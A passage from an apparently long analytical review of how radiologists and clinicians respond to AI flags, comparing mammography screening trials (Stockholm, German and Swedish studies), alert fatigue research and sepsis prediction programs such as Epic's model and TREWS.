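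By the formula for the best criterion, a radiologist with a d' of 1.6 should use criteria about 2.5 apart for these two lists. Prevalence alone shifted the Boston radiologists' criterion by only 0.44, even though prevalence differed more between their two settings than between these lists. If radiologists reacted only to the cases they met, they would probably be too strict with the flagged list and too lenient with the unflagged one. However, they would usually see the AI's scores too, and adding an AI at the same prevalence shifted the Swedish readers' criterion by an amount similar to the Boston shift. Two shifts of that size would still total less than half the ideal distance.

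Little direct evidence exists on how radiologists read lists sorted by AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite one reader study in which radiologists with a high-prevalence list seemed to find more cancers but with somewhat lower specificity, and they expect the opposite with low-prevalence lists. They also criticise earlier studies of AI sorting for reusing decisions that radiologists had made on ordinary, unsorted lists. The Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues has the same limitation.

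Readers' behaviour on the unflagged list is harder to predict from laboratory work, because most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. A stricter criterion is right for this list, within limits, but a shorter search is riskier. The AI failed to flag the cancers in this list, so no mark will prompt a radiologist to look again at a tumour she missed.

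Radiologists may also carry habits from one list to the next. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports "persistent effects of disease prevalence and feedback" in its title. If these effects also occur in screening, a radiologist who turns to the flagged list after a morning of low-risk mammograms might at first demand too much evidence.

Attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of images with many targets, and feedback after each image, made people more willing to report targets when they returned to a low-prevalence search. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes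 the effect as stubborn.

A programme could measure the effect of prevalence in its own lists by adding known cases to them, as Evans and colleagues did. The test cancers for the unflagged list would have to be ones the AI had missed, because cancers it scored highly would never reach that list.

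## What do radiologists do with AI flags in working screening programmes?

In routine screening, radiologists dismiss most flags raised by AI alone. The most detailed evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study in which Lunit's program acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analyses 54,991 women and reports how often the consensus discussion recalled a woman depending on who had flagged her. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

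| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled after consensus | Cancers found among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
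| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

Radiologists recalled women flagged by one colleague three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per woman flagged.

The mismatch is larger in the rows with two flags. Radiologists recalled 14% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, 57% of those flagged by two radiologists, and 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. But the cancer yield was 9.7 per 100 women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, compared with 1.4 for two radiologists and 0.5 for one alone. Radiologists at the discussion knew which women the AI had flagged.

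Two trade reports give slightly different figures from the paper's abstract. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the number of flagged women as 5,480, compared with 5,489 in the abstract. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the recall share for one radiologist as 14.8%, compared with 14.2% in the abstract. The abstract's figures match its own counts. Its total of 1,348 recalls is five lower than the sum of the rows, but this difference is too small to matter.

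The analysis also leaves out 590 women from the main study. Comparing the two sets of totals suggests that a radiologist had flagged about 500 of them and that about 360 were recalled. They may have reported a lump, which doctors would investigate whatever the mammogram looked like. If so, leaving them out makes the comparison between AI and radiologists fairer.

### Reasons to dismiss a flag from the AI

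Grimm (2025) titled an editorial on the results *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. Dembrower and her colleagues are more cautious. They write that radiologists seem to rely differently on a flag from an AI and one from a colleague. According to AuntMinnie, they also point out that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, which could explain the results without mistrust.

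In their 2023 paper on the same study, Dembrower and colleagues suggest a second reason. Radiologists at the discussion know that two colleagues have already read the images and found nothing suspicious, which makes them more inclined to dismiss the AI's flag. This reasoning is partly sound, because two negative readings are evidence against cancer. But a woman flagged by only one radiologist has also had two negative readings, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI. This reasoning would justify recalling her more often only if the AI's negative reading were weaker evidence than a colleague's, and the yields in the table suggest it is stronger.

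The people discussing a case could also use the woman's medical history, which might show that a marked spot is an old scar. A radiologist who flags a woman can describe what looked wrong, while the AI gives only an outline and a number.

Of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged, 11 were invasive and five were either larger than 2 cm or had spread to lymph nodes. These counts come from subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers. The AI marked the correct location in all 19. AuntMinnie describes two of these women. One was 55, had an AI score of 73 and had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node. The other was 49, had an AI score of 54 and had a 6 mm invasive tumour. A threshold slightly higher than the 53.4 used would have left her unflagged.

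Radiologists in Stockholm also rarely followed false flags, recalling 67 (about 4%) of the healthy women whom only the AI had flagged. In Bernstein's experiment with inserted errors, readers wanted further tests for more than 80% of falsely flagged patients. But that experiment used images that readers already found suspicious, whereas two radiologists had cleared the Stockholm women before the discussion began.

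### The cancers among dismissed flags

Whether the radiologists should have recalled more women depends on the chance of cancer in the borderline cases they only just dismissed. The cancer yield among recalled women doesn't measure that chance, so a high yield doesn't prove that they recalled too few. Suppose that 86 of the AI's flags were on suspicious-looking breasts, with a 22% chance of cancer, and the other 1,800 were on obviously harmless findings, with almost no chance. Recalling only the first group would be ideal, and the yield would still be 22%.

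The same problem affects the comparison with human flags. Radiologists could have applied the same standard to both groups and still had a higher average yield after AI flags, if they recalled many women with moderately suspicious findings flagged by a colleague but only a few women with striking findings flagged by the AI.

The yield per flag avoids part of this difficulty because it counts every flagged woman, but it includes only the cancers found after recall. Radiologists dismissed 95% of the flags that came from the AI alone and 86% of those from one radiologist alone. If the AI's dismissed flags included at least as many undetected cancers as those from one radiologist, the AI's true advantage would be at least as large as the table suggests. The ranking would reverse only if the radiologists' dismissed flags included substantially more undetected cancers than the AI's.

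Whether the radiologists were wrong to dismiss the 1,800 women flagged only by the AI depends on how many had cancer. At the illustrative break-even point of 2%, recalling them all would be worthwhile if at least 36 did. Nobody has published that number for Stockholm, but it can be roughly estimated. If interval cancers were as common there as under ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial (1.76 per 1,000 women), about 97 of all the women screened would later have one. If the AI alone had flagged between a quarter and a half of those 97, the dismissed group would include 24 to 48 of them, or 1.3% to 2.7% of the group. That range includes 2%, so this kind of estimate can't show whether the radiologists were wrong.

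Even if the number were known, it would need careful interpretation, because some interval cancers grow after screening and aren't visible at the time. A flag on a woman who develops one of these is right only by luck. Radiologists also wouldn't have to recall all 1,800 women. They could recall only those with the highest scores, who probably have a higher chance of cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and examine the interval cancers that a reader or the AI had flagged but that were dismissed in discussion. The British study by Warren and colleagues, described earlier, did a similar analysis and found that arbitrating readers had overruled the AI's flags for 93 women with cancer.

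### The same arrangement in Germany

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a similar arrangement with a different program, Transpara. Between August 2023 and February 2024, ten radiologists in one German screening unit read the mammograms of 15,356 women, with two radiologists reading each examination. Transpara also scored the examinations, and the investigators sent every one with the top score of 10 to the consensus conference. As in Stockholm, radiologists could not see the AI's results during their first reading but could at the conference.

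The two radiologists alone would have sent 1,403 women to the conference, recalled 689 and found 105 cancers. Adding the AI raised referrals to 2,264, recalls to 838 and cancers found to 115. Flags from the AI alone therefore added 861 referrals, 149 recalls and 10 cancers. The other flags can also be separated using the published results for the AI by itself, and the Stockholm counts can be grouped in the same way.

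| Flagged by | Programme | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers per 100 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| AI alone | Germany | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (7%) | 1.2 |
| Radiologists alone | Stockholm | 2,487 | 623 (25%) | 18 (3%) | 0.7 |
| Radiologists alone | Germany | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 (3%) | 1.2 |
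| AI and at least one radiologist | Stockholm | 1,116 | 644 (58%) | 198 (31%) | 17.7 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | Germany | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 (33%) | 25.4 |

German radiologists also recalled women less often after a flag from the AI alone than after one from colleagues alone, but the gap was smaller than in Stockholm. A flag from colleagues alone was a little over twice as likely to lead to recall as one from the AI alone in Germany, and more than five times as likely in Stockholm.

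The two programmes found almost the same number of cancers per AI-only flag, although the German radiologists recalled nearly four times as large a share of the flagged women. The Stockholm radiologists may have picked out nearly all the detectable cancers with far fewer recalls, and most of the additional German recalls may have been unnecessary. If so, the low Swedish recall share would suggest that the radiologists chose efficiently whom to recall rather than that they distrusted the AI.

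But the similar yields could be a coincidence, and the two sets of flags aren't equivalent. The software used in Germany flagged 8.0% of all examinations, compared with 5.5% in Sweden. Cancer was also more common among the German women, with 7.5 detected per 1,000 compared with 4.3 among the Swedish women. The software came from different companies and may have flagged different kinds of finding. The German yield is also based on ten cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 cancers per 100 flags.

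The German data help explain why the AI's flags are hard to judge. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI detected were invasive, and all nine were luminal-A-like, a type that usually grows slowly. Four were purely lobular cancers, which often distort the surrounding tissue instead of forming an obvious lump. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 lobular cancers in the study, and the average radiologist flagged seven. A radiologist who overlooked such a distortion at first might also doubt it when the AI flags it.

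Slow growth also affects how much harm a missed cancer does. Lehnen and colleagues note that some of these tumours may never have caused harm, and detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis. If the extra cancers a program finds are less dangerous on average, radiologists should require somewhat stronger evidence to recall patients on its flags than on flags that reveal aggressive tumours.

The absence of an AI flag should not be decisive, because radiologists flagged 13 cancers that the AI missed, including one in a woman whose other breast it had marked. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks three common treatment targets. The AI gave three of those four a score of 7 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

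Radiologists seem to have been right to dismiss some of the flags. The investigators found no cancer among the top-scored cases that the AI had flagged only for calcifications with a local score below 75. Excluding such cases would spare radiologists some work, but the investigators noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it would have to be confirmed in other data.

Lehnen and colleagues could not rule out that the AI's score influenced the conference. They also did not follow the women long enough to find cancers among the 712 AI-only flags that the conference dismissed. Their data therefore have the same gap as the Swedish data.

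### The PPV of a flag after humans have looked

In a consensus discussion, radiologists need to know the positive predictive value (PPV) of AI flags on women whom other readers have cleared. This is much lower than the PPV of all the AI's flags, which developers and hospitals usually quote. In Stockholm, 7.2% of all women flagged by the AI had a cancer found at screening, compared with 1.0% of those flagged by the AI alone. In Germany, the figures were 8.3% and 1.2%.

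A Korean study, AI-STREAM, gives a similar figure for all flags. Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* reports that Lunit's program flagged 6.2% of 24,543 women and that 8.7% of those flagged had cancer. The flags were therefore useful as a whole, but they revealed only five cancers that the radiologists had missed. The program also missed 12 cancers that the radiologists recalled.

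The Korean investigators divided the flags into nine ten-point bands of AI score and calculated a PPV for each. A table like this would help a consensus discussion more than the overall PPV of 8.7%, which doesn't distinguish a score of 12 from a score of 95. Ideally, the table would also give the PPV separately for women whom the radiologists had cleared.

Each programme would need its own table, because the same score can mean different things in different programmes. The Korean threshold was 10 and the Stockholm threshold was 53.4, yet the two flagged similar shares of women (6.2% and 5.5%). They used different versions of the same AI software, and the women and the X-ray equipment probably differed too. A radiologist who moved from one hospital to the other would have to relearn what the scores mean.

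### Being asked to look again

In PRAIM, the nationwide German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the AI "safety net" alert described earlier appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. The radiologist then decided whether to accept the alert, before any consensus conference. Accepted alerts led to 541 recalls. The table shows how many of the 2,233 alerts reached each stage.

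| | Share of alerts shown | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 48% | 48% |
| Woman recalled after accepted alert | 24% | 50% |
| Cancer found | 9% | 38% |

Radiologists followed these safety-net alerts far more readily than radiologists in the two third-reader studies followed AI-only flags. They had good reason to, because the alerts led to about nine times as many cancers being found per flag. The program raised an alert for only 1.5% of examinations, a much stricter threshold than in the other two studies. The difference in response is consistent with radiologists adjusting their reliance to the strength of the evidence, although the program and the format of its flags also differed.

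The comparison isn't exact, because the second radiologist may have flagged some of the same women independently. The programme might therefore have found some of the 204 cancers without the accepted alerts. The study also doesn't report how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts, so we can't tell whether accepting 48% of alerts was too many or too few.

The radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, judging by their reading times. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net alert, 30 seconds on those the program left unclassified and 16 seconds on those it tagged "normal". Examinations with alerts would probably have taken longer anyway, because they included a second look and more suspicious images.

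In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the program had tagged "normal", and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer. That is half the illustrative break-even value of 2%, so by that standard the radiologists gave the tag too little weight. For someone who considers a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a needless recall, these recalls would roughly break even.

Radiologists might have overlooked some cancers because the program's normal tag reassured them. In the control group, where they could not see the program's ratings, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, but they found 20. However, they recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group than in the control group (1.2% and 1.1%), which doesn't fit a general drop in vigilance.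 The difference in cancers is also only just larger than chance would often produce. In addition, radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, and Eisemann and colleagues found that this choice was related to how suspicious the examinations were.

After correcting for such differences, they estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while the recall rate changed little, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. They also calculated that if the program cleared all normal-tagged examinations with no human reading, detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group and the recall rate would be 15% lower. Complete reliance on the tag would therefore lose few of the cancers that radiologists find at screening. The calculation doesn't include cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

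### Before and after a hospital adopts AI

The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with the AI in June 2023. In *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls reports that Dembrower said in a talk that the recall rate had since fallen by 26% and cancer detection had risen by 12.2%, despite some initial scepticism among her colleagues. When the AI alone flags a woman, only one radiologist has now cleared her, so radiologists should be less inclined to dismiss the flag than they were in the trial. Measuring the share of AI-only flags that now lead to recall would test this explanation directly.

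The figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison. Dembrower also said that false positives had fallen by 13%, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Most recalled women don't have cancer, so a 26% fall in recalls with more cancers found would imply that needless recalls fell by about a third. The 13% may refer to a different stage of the process.

AI had the opposite effect on recalls in a large American study. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes the work, led by Matthew McCabe of DeepHealth, which makes the program. The study compared radiologists' results before and after their practices introduced the AI. Among 60 general radiologists, who don't specialise in breast imaging, the recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. Cancer detection rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, and the PPV of recall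 rose from 3.38% to 3.89%.

After the AI was introduced, the general radiologists recalled about 13 more women per 1,000 and found about 1.2 more cancers. If the other recalls had stayed the same, about 9% of the added ones would have led to a cancer diagnosis, a higher share than before. The reported PPVs are somewhat lower than the recall and detection rates imply, perhaps because of how they were adjusted. The 35 breast specialists showed no significant change in detection or PPV.

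When a general radiologist cleared a case that the AI had flagged as suspicious, a breast imaging expert reviewed it. Some of the extra recalls and cancers may therefore reflect the experts' decisions, so they are not clear evidence that the general radiologists relied on the AI sensibly. McCabe and colleagues add that the radiologists knew about this review, which may have affected how often they recalled women. The study had no data on interval cancers.

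The examinations before and after also took place at different times. In *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a DeepHealth abstract on the same kind of workflow, the earlier examinations ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the later ones from August to December 2022. Women who had missed screening during the pandemic, for example, may have been more common in one period than the other. A randomised trial avoids this problem.

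### The MASAI trial's final results

MASAI followed both randomly assigned groups for two years, so the investigators could count the cancers that AI-supported screening and ordinary double reading each missed. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Lund University give the main counts.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
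|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. Sensitivity rose with no change in specificity. If the whole screening process is treated as a single reader, its d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the gain did not come simply from a lower threshold for recall.

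The sensitivity figures of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading are hard to compare because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Chance may explain some of the remaining 65. The rest would be cancers that ordinary screening leaves until the next round or later, or that would never have caused symptoms. If most were dangerous tumours caught early, 73.8% overstates how well double reading works, but if many were harmless, 80.5% overstates the benefit of the AI.

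The trial's most important finding about reliance is that interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, did not increase. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and that reader knew the AI's risk score from the start. If low scores had made radiologists careless on a large scale, there should have been many more of these cancers. This is good evidence against severe, harmful over-reliance on low scores in this arrangement.

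Smaller errors could still be hidden in the net fall of 11 interval cancers. For instance, radiologists might have missed 20 cancers because of low scores and prevented 31 other interval cancers because of high ones. They might also have dismissed many correct flags and still done better than double reading.

The trial also can't separate the AI's effects on radiologists' decisions from its effects on how their work was organised, because the program both set the number of readers and showed them scores, marks and labels. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that 3.8% of women in the AI group and 3.7% in the other group went to a consensus meeting. Because the AI group had far fewer readings, radiologists must have sent women to consensus more often per reading. They may have done so because of the AI's flags, or because they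 were more cautious when no colleague would read the same images.

The investigators could run the AI program on the control group's mammograms retrospectively, then compare women with the same score whose radiologists did and did not see it. More interval cancers among low-scoring women in the AI group than in the control group would point to harm from false reassurance or from the loss of the second reader. To separate those two causes, a new trial would have to hide the score from half of the single readers.

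The results also come from a single screening round. AJMC notes that the AI's influence on screening may change over time, so the balance between helpful and harmful reliance could differ after several years of use.

### What EDITH could add

EDITH, a larger British trial, could provide some of the missing information. The British government announced it in February 2025, with plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and to test several AI systems. If the sites use different systems under similar rules, the investigators could compare how often radiologists accept each system's flags, and whether they accept flags from the more accurate systems more often.

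British women normally wait three years between screening rounds, so more of the missed cancers would have time to appear than in Sweden. The trial's size would also help, because screening 100,000 women with AI would produce about 3,400 AI-only flags at the Stockholm rate, enough to divide by score and still have hundreds in each group.

To measure reliance, the sites would need to record who flagged each woman, the AI's score, what the arbitrating readers decided and whether she later had cancer. They could also show a random share of arbitrating readers the marked area without saying whether a colleague or the AI had marked it. If these readers recalled women equally often after both kinds of flag, the gap seen in Stockholm would probably reflect attitudes to the source, but if the gap remained, it would more likely reflect what the AI had marked.

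## Do the findings hold where alerts are frequent?

A radiologist who reads 100 screening mammograms with the example AI sees four or five flags. The typical clinician in one network of New York primary care clinics received far more alerts, with 3.2 reminders and 0.7 drug warnings per visit, or about 390 alerts per 100 visits. The reminders were triggered by simple rules based on information such as a patient's age and diagnosis, but the clinicians' responses are useful evidence of how frequent alerts affect reliance.

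### The causes of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have received many that needed no action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a clinician who dismisses 95% of alerts may be judging them well if only 5% are useful. In a stricter sense, fatigue means that clinicians respond to alerts less often than they would if they received fewer, equally reliable ones.

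Researchers have proposed several causes. Clinicians may learn that most alerts are false (a low PPV), or receive so many that they can't consider each one. They may see the same alert for the same patient repeatedly. Alerts may interrupt them when they can't act. The remedies differ: a better model or a higher threshold raises the PPV, silencing repeats reduces the volume, and a less intrusive display reduces interruption.

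Ancker and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by analysing about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 clinicians received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The table gives the results for reminders after statistical adjustment.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
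|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient within a year | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits per year | No clear difference |
| One more drug warning per visit | 91% higher |

If the first result is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who receives 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.64 per visit. If she received 4.2 and accepted 14%, she would act on 0.59. The last result is in the opposite direction, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that patients who take many medicines explain it.

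The direction of cause is uncertain for repeats too. A reminder about an overdue vaccine may well reappear until someone gives the vaccine, so clinicians who ignore reminders would receive more of them. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. The difference could reflect fatigue or a settled judgement, for example because the patient had refused the vaccine. The measure of workload was also crude, because the number of visits in a year doesn't capture how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

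Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians simply get used to an alert. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study they cite, however, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

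A hospital can test the effect of a low PPV by removing useless alerts, but the override rate can fall even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as before. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the hospital had retired half of all its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those. Of every 100 original alerts, pharmacists would have overridden 93, including the 50 that were retired. If they treated the other 50 as before, they would still override 43 of them, or 86%.

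Better evidence comes from a chart review in which experts judged whether clinicians were right to override drug-interaction warnings. The only factor associated with wrong overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This suggests that a high volume of alerts can worsen clinicians' judgement as well as make them reasonably sceptical.

The evidence on interruption is mostly descriptive. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some also said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they no longer relied on those alerts. A low response rate therefore doesn't always mean that staff feel fatigued.

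*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects, and some nurses ignored the alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes British research in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses with fewer than ten. The two groups may have differed in other ways, including how sick their patients were.

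### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, so many hospitals use programs that calculate each patient's risk and alert staff when it rises. No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis, so false alerts are harder to count than in breast screening, where a biopsy usually can confirm or rule out cancer.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic Systems' widely used health records software. Among 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). By subtraction, it correctly flagged 843 stays, a PPV of 12%.

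Even that figure overstates how much the program helped, because clinicians had already begun treating many of these patients. Only 183 of the alerts, or about one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Counting correct AI flags in a consensus discussion can overstate their benefit in the same way, because clinicians may have already identified those cases.

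The absence of an alert was not very informative either. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and in 5.4% of those without an alert, so the lack of an alert gave nurses little reason to relax.

Epic disputed the Michigan results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and the Michigan researchers considered Epic's billing-code definition too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals, with *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* giving AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

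Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. For comparison, they set each threshold so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits flagged is calculated from their published figures.

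| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits flagged at least once | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV was between 7% and 14%.

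The PPV was lowest in Michigan, even though sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, because the program separated patients with and without sepsis less well in Michigan. A flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth but only 3.5 in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the program works better for infections that begin outside hospital than for complicated cases that develop during a long stay. Applying the same sensitivity and specificity at every prevalence, as in the earlier screening example, would therefore give the wrong PPVs here.

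The last two rows of the table differ because the program recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. In Oregon, about one flagged patient in four developed sepsis during the visit. But a patient can stay above the threshold for hours, and the chance of sepsis beginning within 12 hours of a given high score was only about 4%. The first figure can help a doctor decide whom to watch closely during a stay, but a nurse deciding whether to act now needs the second. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low.

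Neither validation of Epic's program measured how often clinicians responded. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites research in which staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the program's alerts in 2023. Clinicians can examine a patient without clicking on the alert, so staff may have acted on more alerts than they acknowledged. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, many trainees described sepsis alerts as disruptive and unhelpful, possibly because of low PPV, interruptions or both.

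### A sepsis program whose alerts clinicians answered

Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. It screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020, and 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis. It flagged 6.7% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, so its PPV was 25%.

Clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. The published counts imply that they confirmed 71% of the assessed alerts on patients with sepsis and about 25% of those on patients without it, so they were telling alerts apart. About half of the alerts they confirmed were correct, twice the PPV of the alerts alone.

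Clinicians rejected 29% of true alerts, but some of these rejections may not have been mistakes. They were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients could have developed it later. Confirming an alert may also have affected which patients were recorded as having sepsis, since clinicians who suspect it order tests and treatment that help to define a case.

| | Patients flagged | PPV per patient visit | Clinicians' response |
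|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan | 18% | 12% | Not measured |
| Epic, second version, four health systems | 5–19% | 13–26% | Not measured |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 6.7% | 25% | Assessed 89%, confirmed 38% of those |

The high response to TREWS is consistent with clinicians paying more attention when alerts are right more often, but its PPV was no higher than that of Epic's second version in Oregon or at Emory. Other features may have mattered as much. TREWS marked patients with an icon in the clinician's list instead of interrupting with a pop-up, and it showed the reasons for each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study at one hospital that used TREWS, describes a rule-based pop-up that the hospital had used before. Switching from that pop-up to TREWS would change the accuracy of alerts, their number and whether they interrupt clinicians,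 all at the same time.

Alert volume still seemed to matter within TREWS. Clinicians were less likely to assess an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to if they worked in an emergency department or had recently used the program. In the evening and at night, clinicians more often dismissed alerts on patients who did have sepsis, even after adjustment for how the patients presented. None of these comparisons was randomised.

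Clinicians who confirmed an alert within three hours also ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner, after adjustment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a related finding that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours. Mirugwe calls that study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes it as a cohort study, in which researchers follow patients without assigning them to groups. Alerts on obvious cases are easier to confirm quickly, and clinicians would probably have treated those patients sooner anyway. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the program.

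The same review describes a randomised trial of another program in Thailand. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This result is firmer evidence that alerts can change treatment, but it doesn't show how often clinicians followed false alerts.

### Emergency imaging

In emergency imaging, an AI may move a scan with a suspected brain bleed or lung clot to the top of the worklist. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, but the flag affects when she reads it. It can also affect her diagnosis, because she knows why the scan was moved.

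Suppose 20 scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and two show a clot. In random order, a patient waits 95 minutes on average before the reading starts. If the AI flags two scans to be read first and only one of them shows a clot, that patient waits about five minutes. The patient whose clot the AI missed waits about 105 minutes, ten more than without the AI.

With a lower threshold, the AI might flag eight scans, including both clots and six false alarms. The two patients with clots would then wait only 35 minutes on average. If the AI flagged 16 scans, these patients' average wait would rise to 75 minutes, and most of the benefit would be gone. When the queue is long, a few false flags therefore add little delay for patients with clots, but they may delay patients with other emergencies that the AI doesn't look for. When the queue is empty, as on a quiet night, moving a scan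 to the top saves no time.

In the American embolism records described earlier, radiologists rejected a smaller share of flags in the second year than in the first, so the records show no sign of alert fatigue. But they don't show which flags were false or how much time radiologists spent on the false ones.

### AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

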